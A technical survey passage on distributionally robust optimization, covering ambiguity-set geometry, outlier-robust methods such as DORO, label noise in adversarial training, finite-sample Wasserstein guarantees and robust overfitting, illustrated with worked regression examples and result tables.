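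*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) considers ambiguity balls centred on a fitted model. If the model converges to a wrong distribution, a ball that contains the true distribution must keep a radius at least as large as the distance between the two, however much data arrive. Correcting the centre removes this lower bound, and a better ground cost can then further reduce the performance given up for robustness. The correction requires a consistent estimate of how the model differs from the true distribution.

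Two thermometers in one room illustrate the effect of the ground cost. Their readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ almost always agree, so the model $\hat y=2x_1-x_2$ predicts nearly the same as $\hat y=x_1$. With a Euclidean ground cost, $p=2$ and a radius of 0.5, an adversary can raise one reading and lower the other, which adds 1.12 to the model's root-mean-square error. If the ground cost counts moves that separate the readings as ten times as long, the increase falls to 0.37. To use this second ground cost, the modeller has to know that the readings will keep agreeing, because a broken thermometer would produce the kind of disagreement that this cost penalizes.

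Changing the geometry can also change which model is selected. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes data by a few directions and discards the rest. *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) shows that a Euclidean ground cost leaves the ranking of candidate directions unchanged, while an adapted cost favours keeping directions in which the adversary can move data easily. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) uses independence between parts of the data. If the data split into independent low-dimensional parts, an ambiguity set that preserves this independence shrinks faster with more data and contains fewer implausible distributions. If the parts are in fact dependent, the set may exclude the true distribution.

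Small radii give a much better trade-off between mean and variance than large ones. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, show that a little robustness greatly reduces the variance of the reward on new data, while the effect on the mean is almost an order of magnitude smaller. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a small change in the parameters barely alters it. The variance is not at its minimum there, so the same change can lower it substantially. In the four-example regression, the chi-square ball with $\rho=1/3$ raises the average loss by 0.9 percent and cuts the variance of the four losses by a fifth, though this is variance on the training sample. Gotoh and colleagues suggest choosing the radius by resampling the data and plotting the mean against the variance.

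Robustness to adversarial perturbations limits how small the radius can be. Under the bounds in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), robustness to a given perturbation on test data typically requires a somewhat larger budget in training, but too large a budget may hurt performance on unaltered data.

### One wrong label

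Suppose the fourth example of the regression should have the label 4, so that a slope of 1 fits all the correct labels, but someone has typed 6 or 2 instead. Against the model $\hat y=x$, the 2-Wasserstein adversary uses its whole budget on this example, the chi-square ball doubles its weight, and group DRO puts all the weight on its group. The harm to the trained model depends on more than how much each method emphasizes the example. The table gives the slope that each method fits with each wrong label, and the average squared loss of that slope on the correct labels. The Wasserstein balls have radius 0.5, the chi-square ball has $\rho=1/3$, and the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

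| Training method | Slope, typed as 6 | Loss on correct labels | Slope, typed as 2 | Loss on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.27 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Chi-square ball | 1.29 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Group DRO | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2-Wasserstein ball | 1.22 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Infinity-Wasserstein ball | 1.15 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The two reweighting methods move the slope towards the error whether the wrong label is too high or too low. The Wasserstein balls shrink the slope towards zero in both cases, which helps when the wrong label is too high and hurts when it is too low. So a Wasserstein adversary can concentrate entirely on a bad example and still produce a better model than ordinary training would.

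### Outliers in real data

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on COMPAS, a real dataset with 5,049 training examples for predicting whether a person will reoffend. They compared ordinary training with CVaR and chi-square DRO, measuring accuracy on average and on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped up and down between epochs. Their training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimizer was working.

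Zhai and colleagues then removed likely outliers. They trained a model in the ordinary way, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped a random 20 percent of the remaining labels, ordinary training got slightly worse and DRO much worse.

The label flipping is stronger evidence than the deletions because the flipped labels are known to be wrong. The deletions removed a fifth of the data based on loss alone, and some of those examples may have been correct but unusual.

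### Label noise in adversarial training

Although adversarial training cannot give a wrong label more weight, its perturbations can make correct labels wrong. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) point out that a perturbed image keeps the clean image's label even though the perturbation has distorted the true distribution of labels. They use this mismatch to explain robust overfitting, where test accuracy under attack starts to fall partway through training, and why it depends on the perturbation radius. Their method recalibrates the labels automatically and adds no hyperparameters to tune.

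*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD training and TRADES, deliberately adding label noise at several rates. Like ordinary networks, these reached their best test accuracy before they fitted the noisy labels. PGD training failed to converge at a noise rate of 80 percent. Accuracy under attack also declined late in training without added noise, so label errors in the dataset can't fully explain robust overfitting.

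Label noise can even ease robust overfitting. *NoiLIn* (2021) injects wrong labels into a training set assumed to be clean and finds that adversarial training benefits from a noise rate of 40 percent or more, whereas ordinary training benefits from 20 percent or less. It redraws the affected examples each epoch, so the network can't memorize any particular wrong label. Fixed errors could therefore still be harmful, but neither experiment shows adversarial training amplifying errors the way CVaR does.

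### Discarding the highest losses

The remedy of Zhai and colleagues, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training distribution consists of arbitrary outliers. It takes the DRO risk of whichever remaining $1-\epsilon$ of the data makes that risk lowest:

$$\inf_{P'}\Big\{\text{DRO risk under }P'\ :\ P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P'+\epsilon\tilde P'\ \text{for some }\tilde P'\Big\}.$$

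In practice each training step does the following:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples, compute their losses and sort them.
2. Discard the $\lfloor\epsilon n\rfloor$ examples with the highest losses.
3. Compute the DRO risk of the rest and take a gradient step on it.

With a batch of 100, $\epsilon=0.01$ and CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$, each training step drops the worst example and trains on roughly the next 20. The modeller has to choose $\epsilon$ as well as the usual $\alpha$, and $\epsilon$ should be at least the true share of outliers.

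The table gives accuracy on the worst predefined group, in percent. The method chose $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ by grid search.

| Dataset | Ordinary | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-square DRO | Chi-square with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO scored higher than the matching DRO method every time, but several of the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, and the chi-square gain on CelebA is well within the noise. DORO didn't always improve average accuracy, which on CelebA was 95.0 percent with ordinary training, 83.9 with chi-square DRO and 82.2 with chi-square DORO. It improved stability more clearly. The standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs on CelebA fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-square DRO,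 compared with 0.7 for ordinary training.

Zhai and colleagues also bound the damage outliers can still do. If the fourth moment of the loss is bounded, the gap to the best possible CVaR is of order $\epsilon^{3/4}$, and for chi-square DRO it is of order $\epsilon^{1/4}$. No learner can improve on these rates. At $\epsilon=0.01$ they are about 0.03 and 0.32 before constants, so chi-square DRO is much harder to protect from outliers.

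Discarding examples makes the objective nonconvex, and the search can end up discarding the wrong ones. In the regression, suppose each step drops the example with the highest loss and minimizes the average loss of the other three. Starting from the ordinary slope of 1.27, the search drops the fourth example and reaches the correct slope of 1. Starting from any slope between 1.29 and 1.5, it drops the third example, which is correct, and settles at 1.38. The group DRO solution of 1.32 lies in this range. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the DORO risk of a neural network is generally difficult.

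*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same trimming to a smooth form of DRO that tends to overemphasize outliers even though it does not optimize the worst case directly.

### Outlier-robust Wasserstein balls

A wrong example far from the rest can also distort the Wasserstein distance, because moving it back is expensive. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, therefore measure the distance after deleting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass:

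$$W_p^{\varepsilon}(P,Q)=\inf_{P':\ \mathrm{TV}(P',P)\le\varepsilon}W_p(P',Q),$$

where TV is total variation. Their ambiguity set contains the distributions within $W_p^\varepsilon$ distance $\rho$ of the contaminated data that also satisfy a limit on their spread, such as a bounded covariance.

The adversary chooses what to delete, and it prefers to delete examples with low losses. As a result the guarantee works differently from trimming. Let $\hat\ell$ be the loss of the model that the method picks, $\ell_\star$ the loss of the best model for the clean distribution $P_0$, and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of $\ell_\star$. Since $P_0$ lies in the set,

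$$\mathbb E_{P_0}[\hat\ell]\ \le\ \sup_Q\mathbb E_Q[\hat\ell]\ \le\ \sup_Q\mathbb E_Q[\ell_\star]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{P_0}[\ell_\star]+L\,\sup_Q W_1(Q,P_0).$$

The limit on spread keeps the last term finite. A cluster with 1 percent of the mass at distance $D$ from the centre adds about $0.01D^2$ to the variance, so if the standard deviation is at most $\sigma$, the cluster cannot be much further than $10\sigma$ from the centre.

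The method first estimates the centre of the data with a trimmed mean in each coordinate. It then replaces the covariance limit with a limit on the mean squared distance from this centre and solves the dual problem. The dual takes a CVaR at level $1-\varepsilon$ of a penalized worst-case loss. When the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions, the dual becomes a finite convex program.

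When the data have $d$ dimensions and covariance at most the identity, the excess risk for $p=1$ is of order $L(\rho+\sqrt{d\varepsilon})$, and no method can do better in general. With 100 features and 1 percent outliers, $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ is 1. If the best model's loss depends on only $k$ linear features, $k$ replaces $d$. Achieving these rates requires knowing, up to constant factors, the size $\rho$ of the Wasserstein perturbation and either the outlier fraction $\varepsilon$ or the spread of the data. Upper bounds on all three quantities give a weaker guarantee.

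Nietert and colleagues tested the method on linear regression with ten dimensions and at most 100 examples, a tenth of which they corrupted by multiplying inputs by 8 and labels by −64. The method had low excess risk when the assumed fraction of outliers was correct or twice the true value. They designed the corruption so that the excess risk of standard Wasserstein DRO would grow without limit as the multiplier increased, so the test confirms the theory but doesn't show how often real data are this bad.

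### Cleaning the data inside the optimizer

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) criticizes both remedies. DORO's algorithm has no proven error bound. As $\rho$ goes to zero, the outlier-robust ball becomes a variant of CVaR, which is itself sensitive to outliers. In the regression with $\varepsilon=1/4$ and no limit on spread, the adversary raises the risk of $\hat y=x$ from 1 to 1.33 by deleting a correct example.

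Their diagnosis is that contamination happens before training and distribution shift after it, a distinction they share with Blanchet and colleagues. Someone defending against future shift should assume the worst distribution. Someone repairing past damage already has the damaged data and can look for the most favourable correction, which leads to

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)],$$

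where $\mathcal R$ is a set of plausible clean versions of the data. In the regression, let $\mathcal R$ allow labels to move by 0.5 on average. Moving the fourth label from 6 to 4 uses the whole allowance and gives zero loss at a slope of 1, and no other slope reaches zero. With an allowance of 0.6, every slope from 0.96 to 1.2 does, so too large a correction set throws away information.

Li and colleagues handle the contamination and the shift separately. They consider linear predictors with convex losses whose slope never exceeds a constant $\zeta$, and a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around the clean distribution. For losses such as the absolute, hinge and logistic, the worst-case risk over this ball equals the ordinary risk plus the exact penalty described earlier, here $\rho\zeta$ times a norm of the coefficients. A primal-dual algorithm minimizes this sum. Its parameter updates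 depend on the data only through an average of the inputs, each multiplied by a bounded number. At every step, the algorithm estimates this average with a method from robust statistics that tolerates a fraction $\epsilon$ of arbitrary examples.

In the regression, a loss with a bounded slope already limits much of the damage from a wrong label. With the absolute loss and any radius below 0.5, the best slope is exactly 1 whether the typist entered the label as 6 or 2. The robust average is needed for errors in the inputs. If the fourth input were 40 instead of 4, with the correct label 4, the absolute loss alone would give a slope of 0.1.

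The error in the worst-case objective is of order $\|\theta^*\|\sigma\zeta\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\theta^*$ is the optimal coefficient vector, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the inputs in every direction, and $\epsilon$ is the contaminated fraction of the data. The number of features $d$ does not appear in this expression, but the sample size must be of order $d/\epsilon$ up to logarithms, or 10,000 examples for 100 features at 1 percent contamination. The algorithm must be given $\epsilon$, $\sigma$ and the distance from its starting point to the optimum. The theorem does not cover neural networks, or the squared loss, whose worst case over a 1-Wasserstein ball is infinite.

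### Rare groups and errors

Suppose 99 percent of a hospital's records follow one pattern and 1 percent follow another. In one hospital the 1 percent are patients with a rare condition, and in a second hospital they come from a faulty machine. If the recorded numbers are the same, every algorithm returns the same model for both. But the model should fit the 1 percent in the first hospital and ignore them in the second, so it will be wrong for at least one hospital. No reweighting or trimming rule can fix this, because the data don't contain the information that separates the two cases.

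DORO's assumptions resolve the ambiguity in favour of error. If a group makes up less than $\epsilon$ of the data, the group itself fits the definition of contamination. Zhai and colleagues do prove that the worst group's risk is at most the larger of three times the DORO risk and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group and $\sigma^2$ here bounds the mean squared loss. But that bound on the squared loss alone already limits the group's risk to $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the theorem improves on this only for groups larger than about 9 percent of the data.

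The smallest of the 16 CelebA groups makes up about 0.8 percent of the images. DORO had its highest worst-group accuracy when it discarded 0.5 percent, which Zhai and colleagues conjecture is the dataset's true noise level. Worst-group accuracy rose, so the discarded images cannot have been mostly from the worst-performing groups. Discarding more images eventually lowered that accuracy.

Under a limit on spread, a small cluster instead counts as valid if it lies close enough to the rest, so a rare group that really is far away is lost. In group DRO, the modeller declares which examples form a group, which avoids the question of whether a cluster is valid, but the method assumes that the labels inside the group are correct. Five wrong labels among the 56 waterbirds on land would be 0.1 percent of the training set but 9 percent of the group, and if that group received all the weight, each error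 would count 86 times as much as in ordinary training. Zhai and colleagues suggest extending their trimming to group DRO, which would require a separate estimate of the error rate in each group.

Their own experiments also relied on outside information, since they chose each final model by its accuracy on the worst group of a validation set with group labels. They tried choosing without those labels, for example by the lowest CVaR or DORO risk on the validation set, but found none of these strategies satisfactory.

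## Sampling error and guarantees for unseen data

Even an error-free training sample differs from the distribution it came from, because chance decides which examples end up in it. The radius of a Wasserstein ball around the sample can cover this sampling error, in which case it should shrink as the sample grows. The radius can also cover an attack or a shift that happens after training, and more data is no reason to reduce it then. Birrell and Shen sort earlier statistical results by this distinction. A shrinking radius suits regularization against overfitting, and a fixed one suits adversarial training.

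### How far the sample is from the truth

Suppose a distribution has mass 0.9 at 0 and 0.1 at 10, and a share $s$ of $n$ examples drawn from it lands at 10. The $p$-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution is then $10\,|s-0.1|^{1/p}$. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is 10 unless $s$ is exactly 0.1. The typical error in $s$ is its standard deviation, $0.3/\sqrt n$.

| Sample size | Typical error in the share | 1-Wasserstein | 2-Wasserstein | Infinity-Wasserstein | Chance of an exact match |
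|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.73 | 10 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 10 | 0.13% |

So a ball of finite order and modest radius eventually contains the true distribution, while for any budget below 10, the ball used in adversarial training becomes less likely to contain it as data accumulate. Adversarial risk on the sample can therefore be lower than the true risk. Suppose a model's loss is 0 within distance 1 of the point 0, and 1 within distance 1 of the point 10. Its true risk is 0.1. If only 7 of 100 examples land at 10, its adversarial risk on the sample with a budget of 1 is 0.07. The adversarial risk is below the true risk in 45 percent of samples of 100.

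Guarantees for adversarial training must therefore add an error term, as the 2017 certificate does for the penalized problem. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) bounds the gap between the adversarial risk of a trained ReLU network and the best achievable by a smooth function or a network of the same kind. The bound shrinks at the rate $n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$, up to logarithms, where $d$ is the number of input features and $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the target. With ten features and $\alpha=2$ the rate is $n^{-1/13}$, so halving the bound takes about 8,000 times as much data. Part of that slowness comes from approximating an unknown function with a network rather than from sampling.

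If changing a label has infinite transport cost, every distribution in a finite-order Wasserstein ball around the sample has the same class proportions as the sample. The true proportions usually differ slightly, so results that need the true distribution to lie inside the ball require a finite cost for changing a label.

### A ball large enough to contain the truth

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, gave the first guarantee that holds at a finite sample size. They use the 1-Wasserstein distance and assume that the data have light tails, meaning that $\mathbb E[\exp(\|z\|^a)]$ is finite for some $a>1$. Bounded data always satisfy this. A concentration theorem by Fournier and Guillin then limits the probability that the sample lies far from the truth. If an example has $m$ coordinates, with $m\neq2$, and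 $n$ is large enough, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$ when its radius is

$$\rho_n=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/\max(m,2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $m$ and the tails. Once the truth is in the ball, the worst-case risk is at least the true risk. This holds for every model simultaneously, however complex the model family.

Because the guarantee is so general, the radius shrinks slowly, in proportion to $n^{-1/m}$. Halving it takes $2^m$ times as much data, or about a thousand times as much for ten coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, $n^{-1/m}$ is still 0.996 with 50,000 examples.

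Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves call this radius over-conservative in practice, because the constants make the ball larger than necessary and the formula ignores the training data. The worst-case risk may also exceed the true risk even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or resampling the data.

### A radius of order one over the square root of n

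The bound can hold even when the ball does not contain the true distribution, so a much smaller radius can be enough. Suppose the data are 10,000 draws from a standard Gaussian with 100 features. The nearest training point to a new draw is typically about 11 away, so the 1-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution is at least about 11. For a linear loss $w^\top z$, the worst-case risk over a ball of radius $\rho$ is the sample mean of the loss plus $\rho\|w\|$. The sample mean of the data differs from the true mean by about $\sqrt{100/10{,}000}=0.1$, so a radius slightly above 0.1 puts the worst-case risk above the true risk for every linear loss at once.

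*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) extends this reasoning to general losses. Gao credits Blanchet and co-workers with an earlier argument, in which the ball only has to contain some distribution under which the best model for the true distribution is also optimal. That argument also gives a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, but only in the limit of large samples with the dimension held fixed.

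Gao's argument compares two quantities that both depend on how much the loss varies with the data. A small ball adds roughly $\rho$ times the variation of the loss to the risk, which is the slope or gradient penalty described earlier. The sampling error of the average loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ times the same variation. With a suitable $\rho_n$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, the first therefore covers the second, and with high probability

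$$\mathbb E_{P}[\ell(\theta;z)]\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho_n}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]+\epsilon_n\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

where $P$ is the true distribution and $\epsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$, again up to logarithms.

The result needs assumptions that the containment argument does not:

- The order $p$ lies between 1 and 2, and the true distribution satisfies a transportation-information inequality, $W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)}$ for every $Q$ and some constant $\tau$.
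- For $p=1$ the losses are Lipschitz and reach their steepest slope far from the data. For $p=2$ their gradients are Lipschitz.
- The model family is not too complex. For a smooth family with $k$ parameters, the basic version of the theorem sets the radius to order $\sqrt{k/n}$, and a finer argument sometimes removes the dependence on $k$.

Every bounded distribution satisfies the inequality for $p=1$. For $p=2$ the inequality is much stricter, and the distribution on 0 and 10 violates it. Moving a small share $\delta$ of the mass from one point to the other gives a divergence of about $5.6\,\delta^2$ and a 2-Wasserstein distance of $10\sqrt\delta$, so no constant $\tau$ satisfies the inequality for all small $\delta$.

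### Bounds without an error term

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove $\epsilon_n$ for the 2-Wasserstein distance. Their theorem also lets one radius serve both purposes. There is a $\rho_n$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ such that, with high probability, the worst-case risk over a ball of radius $\rho$ around the sample is at least the risk under every distribution within

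$$\sqrt{\rho(\rho-\rho_n)}$$

of the truth. If $\rho=0.5$ and $\rho_n=0.1$, the model has a guarantee against shifts of up to 0.45. Subtracting the sampling allowance from the radius would give only 0.4.

The guarantees assume bounded data and smooth losses whose gradients are not zero at every data point. Without the gradient condition, the worst-case risk may not rise enough to cover sampling error. The loss above is flat around 0 and 10, so an adversary has to move mass by more than 1 to gain anything, and a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ raises the risk by at most $\rho^2$. With 10,000 examples and $\rho=1/\sqrt n=0.01$, the increase is at most 0.0001, while the typical sampling error is 0.003.

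*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) drops the smoothness and gradient conditions. It allows any continuous ground cost that is zero only when the two points coincide, and any suitably compact family of continuous losses on a compact space, which includes ReLU networks with bounded weights. The bound is still exact and the radius still has order $1/\sqrt n$, but this radius limits the average transport cost. For squared-distance cost, it corresponds to a 2-Wasserstein radius of order $n^{-1/4}$, the rate that the flat loss requires.

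Their assumptions exclude the usual form of adversarial training because its ground cost is not continuous. The compactness assumption also excludes squared loss on unbounded data. For that case, Stefansson and colleagues bound the error at the training inputs instead. The constants are also large. If the losses never exceed 1, the smallest allowed radius is more than $48\,\mathcal I/\sqrt n$, where $\mathcal I$ measures the complexity of the family and grows like the square root of the number of parameters. Even with $\mathcal I=1$ and a critical radius of 1, the theorem applies only with more than 36,000 examples.

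The critical radius is the smallest radius at which the adversary can move all the data to the worst point for some model in the family. Beyond it, that model's worst-case risk is its highest possible loss, whatever the data. For example, suppose 90 percent of the mass is at 0, the rest is at 10, and the loss is highest only at 10. Moving all the mass to 10 then requires an average distance of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Both papers therefore guarantee useful bounds only for a range of radii.

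### Convergence at a fixed radius

A valid upper bound can still be loose. Birrell and Shen prove that, for a fixed adversarial budget, the lowest worst-case risk on the sample approaches the lowest worst-case risk on the population when losses are bounded and Lipschitz in the input. If the losses never exceed $M$, the probability that one value exceeds the other by more than a complexity term plus $t$ is at most $\exp(-2nt^2/M^2)$. With 10,000 examples and $M=1$, $t$ is 0.012 at 95 percent confidence. Their result covers both the hard budget of PGD training and soft penalties that allow an example to leave the $\varepsilon$-ball.

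They also treat sets in which the adversary both moves and reweights examples. The distance from $P$ to $Q$ in these sets is

$$\inf_{\eta}\big\{D_f(\eta\,\|\,P)+C(\eta,Q)\big\},$$

where $C$ is a transport cost. The adversary reweights $P$ into $\eta$ and then moves $\eta$ to $Q$, and one radius limits the sum of the two costs. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a hard $\varepsilon$-ball, raising the share of night scenes from 10 to 10.1 percent and brightening every image by less than $\varepsilon$ costs only about 0.000006. Neither an infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ nor any f-divergence ball that allows only reweighting contains such a shift. WARDEN, the method for language models, uses this kind of set.

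The guarantee for the combined sets applies only to classification and requires enough examples of each class. The probability of failure includes a term $\exp(-2n(p_y-p_0)^2)$ for each class $y$, where $p_y$ is the class's share and $p_0$ is a chosen lower limit. For a class with a 10 percent share, a limit of 5 percent and $n = 1{,}000$ examples, the term is 0.7 percent.

A central limit theorem gives the shape of the sampling error as well as a bound on its size. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) proves two such theorems for the lowest adversarial risk over all classifiers, using a version of the 0-1 loss that allows randomized predictions. The first shows that the sample value has an approximately Gaussian error around its own expected value, which is generally lower than the population value, as with the lower bounds computed on image samples. The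 second is centred at the population value, but for a smoothed version of the risk.

Both theorems require the dual transport problem to have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports. Their proofs also use the regularity of the ground cost. The cost for a hard budget jumps from zero to infinity, so it lacks this regularity. In one of their examples, three points from different classes can just reach a common point, and moving one of them by an arbitrarily small amount separates it from the other two. If the classes are equally common, the lowest adversarial error then drops from 2/3 to 1/3. The theorems describe the best possible classifier, so they do not provide confidence intervals for the risk of a trained network.

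### Robust overfitting

In practice, the gap between sample and population appears as robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack starts to fall on test images partway through training while it continues to rise on training images. The fall usually begins shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Rice, Wong and Kolter, who drew attention to the effect in 2020, found that common remedies such as explicit regularization and data augmentation did no better than stopping training early.

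Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust test accuracy peaked at 52.9 percent and ended at 45.2 percent. With the softened Wasserstein method of Bui and colleagues, accuracy peaked at 53.2 percent and ended at 46.6 percent, so letting the examples share a perturbation budget did little to prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the decline to sampling error. Label mismatch, proposed by Dong and colleagues, may also contribute.

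### A separate allowance for sampling error

Their remedy gives each purpose its own budget. The ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ for which some intermediate distribution $Q'$ satisfies

$$W_p(\hat P_n,Q')\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q'\,\|\,Q)\le\gamma.$$

The radius $\varepsilon$ covers perturbations, and $\gamma$ covers sampling error. In the example where 7 of 100 draws equal 10, the 2-Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution is 1.73, but the divergence of the sample from the true distribution is only 0.0055.

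The order of the arguments in the divergence matters. The usual Kullback-Leibler ball contains only reweightings of the sample, so it never contains a true distribution that has a density. Here $Q$ is the second argument, so the divergence stays finite when $Q$ puts mass where $Q'$ has none. At $\gamma=0.1$, $Q$ can put up to 9.5 percent of its mass on arbitrary points. The transport step can also spread each example over its neighbourhood, so the set can contain distributions with densities.

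With probability at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m(\delta)},\qquad \delta=\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\operatorname{diam}+1}\Big)^p,$$

the worst-case risk over this set is at least the true risk for every model. Here $\operatorname{diam}$ is the diameter of the data space, and $m(\delta)$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover it. The theorem makes no assumption about the complexity of the model family. For data between 0 and 1 with $p=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, ten balls are enough, and about 470 examples give 95 percent confidence.

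The covering number grows exponentially with dimension, so the curse of dimensionality applies again. Liu and colleagues reply that real images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and cite an estimate of about 26 for CIFAR-10. But ten balls per dimension would still give $10^{26}$ balls, and the theorem would require far more images than anyone could collect.

The training method approximates the set. It finds adversarial examples with the search of Bui and colleagues, then computes the worst weights $p_i$ on the $n$ examples of the batch under the constraint

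$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(n\,p_i)\le\gamma,$$

and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. In the four-example regression, with inputs moved by 0.5 and $\gamma=0.1$, the weight of the fourth example rises from 0.25 to 0.47 and the risk from 1.75 to 3.05. If its label is a typing error, the method amplifies the error, as other reweighting methods do. The computed loss also leaves out the mass that $Q$ could put on points outside the batch, so it can lie below the worst-case risk in the theorem, and the guarantee does not carry over to it.

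The table gives percent accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 under a ten-step PGD attack with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The third method, by Bennouna and co-authors, combines a Kullback-Leibler term with a different distance for perturbations.

| Training method | Clean | Highest robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.8 | 52.9 | 45.2 | 7.8 |
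| Softened Wasserstein ball | 83.9 | 53.2 | 46.6 | 6.6 |
| Bennouna and co-authors | 84.0 | 51.2 | 47.3 | 3.9 |
| Wasserstein plus Kullback-Leibler | 83.3 | 52.0 | 48.6 | 3.4 |

The added term roughly halved the fall. Under AutoAttack, the new method scored 44.1 percent and PGD training scored 41.6. On a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, the fall shrank from 6.8 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, it shrank only from 7.5 to 5.9. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.2 reduced overfitting further but lowered clean accuracy to 80.4 percent.

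The new method improves the final network's robust accuracy, but its peak robust accuracy was about a point lower than that of PGD training. Someone who stops training at the best epoch therefore gains nothing from the new method on this measure. Finding that epoch requires a separate validation set, though, and the peaks in the table are slightly optimistic because they are the best test scores at any epoch.
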